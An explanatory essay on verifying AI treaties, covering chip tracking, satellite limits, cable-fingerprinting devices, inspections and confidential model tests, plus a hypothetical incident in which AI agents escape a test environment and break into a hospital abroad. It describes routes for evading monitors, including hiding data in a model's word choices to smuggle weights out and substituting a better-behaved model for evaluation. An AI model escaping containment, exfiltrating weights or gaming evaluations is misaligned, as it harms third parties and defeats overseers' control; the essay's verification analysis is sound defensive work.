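Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so many proposals for AI agreements start by counting them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals and divided the task into three parts: making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, making sure those sites do only permitted work, and finding the chips that are already elsewhere.

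The first part is the easiest. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. A monitor could register each new chip at the factory, follow it through packaging and confirm that it reached an approved data centre.

Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The buildings it has identified contain 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. Analysts can usually recognise a data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment if it has at least 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, which draw about 10 megawatts. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

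The figure of 10,000 comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, the American rule of November 2026 on rented chips applies from about 760 H100s, so a data centre could break that rule and look ordinary from above.

A chip register can prove how many known chips are at a site, but not what they are computing. It also shows a rival where a country's data centres are and roughly how much computing power they have in total, which would help the rival plan sabotage or judge who is ahead in an AI race. A state could evade the count by putting chips in small or unusual sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or pictures would reveal chips on the seabed.

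A state could also spread its training over many small clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would work better than site searches in that case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking new chips technically feasible today. But they don't cover legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

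### Checking what the chips did

A state that admits to having a data centre could still lie about its work there. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The whole check would run as follows:

1. The device overwrites the parts of each message in which the operator could hide a code. It sends messages on at fixed intervals, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
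2. It calculates a fingerprint of the contents, like the one in A's draft notice, and passes only that to the checking state.
3. The operator stores the contents.
4. The checking state later picks fingerprints at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
5. Computers there repeat the calculation and report whether it matches what the operator declared.

If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records at random would have a 96% chance of exposing it. A simple optical splitter lets each state watch the relevant signals, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

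The weak point is the model's own output. A language model often has several almost equally good next words, and an operator could hide a message in the choice between them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could smuggle a terabyte, enough for an entire model, out of a very large data centre this way in under three days. Radio signals or power lines could also carry data past the device. The designers haven't yet built a demonstration version, which they expect to take a small team a few months.

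*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) distinguishes checking that records are intact, which is done by matching fingerprints, from checking that the computation was honest, which is done by repeating selected parts of it.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a test that takes less computation. The checker follows a random path through the network from the output to the input and confirms that the numbers along it agree with a sealed copy of the model. This can show that the sealed model produced a given answer, provided the operator sealed the right model.

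### Inspectors and confidential tests

Both governments could instead appoint a third party. Its inspectors would visit on a schedule or at short notice, check the chips and cameras, compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, and report only whether the site met the terms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and doesn't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, meant to catch an operator who is deceiving the inspectors, isn't yet feasible.

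Such a visit shows only what was in the building that day, so an operator could move equipment or work to another site beforehand. The visit also depends on inspectors keeping secrets from their own governments, and the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq gives China a reason to doubt that they would.

A confidential test examines the model instead of the building. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a pilot test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The pilot placed the model and a set of private safety questions in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory. The design hides the questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers.

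A test can prove how one model answered one set of questions, but a dishonest operator might submit a better-behaved model than the one it uses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would confirm which model was tested and reveal only the result. The questions would also stay secret, so the developer couldn't train the model to behave well only on them.

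Rivals would have trouble trusting the hardware. The pilot used American chips in Google's own cloud, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept as neutral. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique that could rule out sabotage of a chip by a capable state.

Two wider doubts apply to most of these methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that checks may be very hard to protect against a cheater with highly capable AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that published work on verification could guide evaders.

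### Evidence for the hospital

Counting A's chips would hardly help B's minister, because several hundred agents could probably run on far fewer chips than a satellite search can find, and B already knows that the traffic came from A. The tools for checking computation are more useful, but engineers designed them for treaties on AI development, and none of the pilots described here involved an escaped agent.

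A recorder on the company's outgoing cable would produce the best early evidence. If it were outside the systems the agents could reach, they couldn't falsify its recordings the way they might falsify the company's own logs. A could hand over only the traffic to and from the hospital, and B could match it with the hospital's records. That would reveal some network addresses, but no model weights and nothing about how the test environment worked.

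The fingerprint in A's draft notice protects the records only against changes made after the shutdown. The company could cover the earlier period by sending fingerprints to a neutral keeper every few minutes during every large test. It should first add a long random number to each record, because B could otherwise guess the contents of a short record, such as a start time, by calculating fingerprints for every possibility until one matched. If each record has its own fingerprint, A can later disclose the few that concern the hospital and keep the rest secret.

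A neutral laboratory could replay the attack to test whether somebody ordered it. It would give a sealed copy of the model the recorded instructions and the recorded replies from the network, and see whether the model took the same steps. If someone had told the agents to disable the hospital and then deleted that order from the record, the replay would probably differ from the original run. B would learn only whether the two runs matched. Cankaya and colleagues say that exact replay is already possible when the hardware, the software and the way the computer groups its tasks stay the same. The company would have to record all of these during the test, and both governments would have to trust the laboratory with the model.

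The laboratory could also rerun the test from the beginning, without any order to attack, and count how often agents escape. Even a low rate can explain the incident. If each of 300 agents had an independent 1% chance of escaping, at least one would get out 95% of the time. Finding no escapes would prove little, since at that rate 100 single-agent runs would produce none 37% of the time. Agents may also escape more often when they cooperate than when they run alone.

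The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open | What B learns about A | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable records matched with the hospital's logs | What the agents did | Who wanted it | Some addresses | Hours |
| Fingerprints deposited during the test | Nobody has changed those records since | Whether the records were complete | Almost nothing | Hours |
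| Replay of the recorded run | The recorded instructions were enough to cause the break-in | Aims built in during training | Match or no match | Weeks |
| New runs of the test | Agents can escape without an order | Whether these agents did | How often they escape | Weeks |
| Audit of contracts and messages | No order in the files searched | Orders given elsewhere | The auditor's finding | Months |

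On the first night, B could have good evidence of what happened but almost none of why. Its own investigators could look for clues to the cause by checking whether the agents had gone straight to the hospital's critical systems or moved through many others first. The second pattern would fit an accident somewhat better, though an attacker could imitate it.

### Proof of an accident

Two sets of independent records can establish almost beyond doubt that an event happened, but not that nobody intended it, because B can't search A's whole government for an order. A can only rule out particular ways someone might have arranged the attack. For example, a successful replay makes a deleted instruction unlikely, and an audit can show that the company's accounts record no contract with A's intelligence service.

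None of these checks would rule out that an official in A knew the test environment was weak and let the test go ahead, hoping the agents would get out and damage something abroad. The agents would have received no order, so the replay would still match and the new runs would still produce escapes. The evidence would be what the official knew and said beforehand, and B would be more likely to get it from a witness or an intercepted message than from anything A chose to send.

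A neutral investigator should therefore state exactly what the investigation covered, for example, "we found no instruction to attack the hospital in the records of this test". B can use such a finding even if it doubts A's government, because the finding depends on the records and the laboratory. A broader statement, such as "the incident was an accident", would require the investigator to vouch for people nobody had questioned.
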